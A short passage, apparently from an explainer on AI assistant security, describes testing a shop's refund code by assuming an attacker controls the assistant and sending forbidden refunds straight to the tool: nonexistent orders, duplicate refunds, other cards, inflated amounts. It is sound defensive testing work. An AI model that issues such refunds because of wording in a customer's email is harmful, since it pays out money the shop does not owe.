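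The shop can also test its refund code without trying to fool the model. The tester assumes that an attacker controls the assistant, and sends forbidden requests straight to the refund tool, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, a second refund, a refund to a different card, or a €41 refund for a scratch. If the code rejects every one, an attacker can't get those refunds paid by wording an email better. Attackers can still look for gaps in the rules, for example by returning an empty box so that the warehouse records a return, but they could do that before the shop had an assistant.
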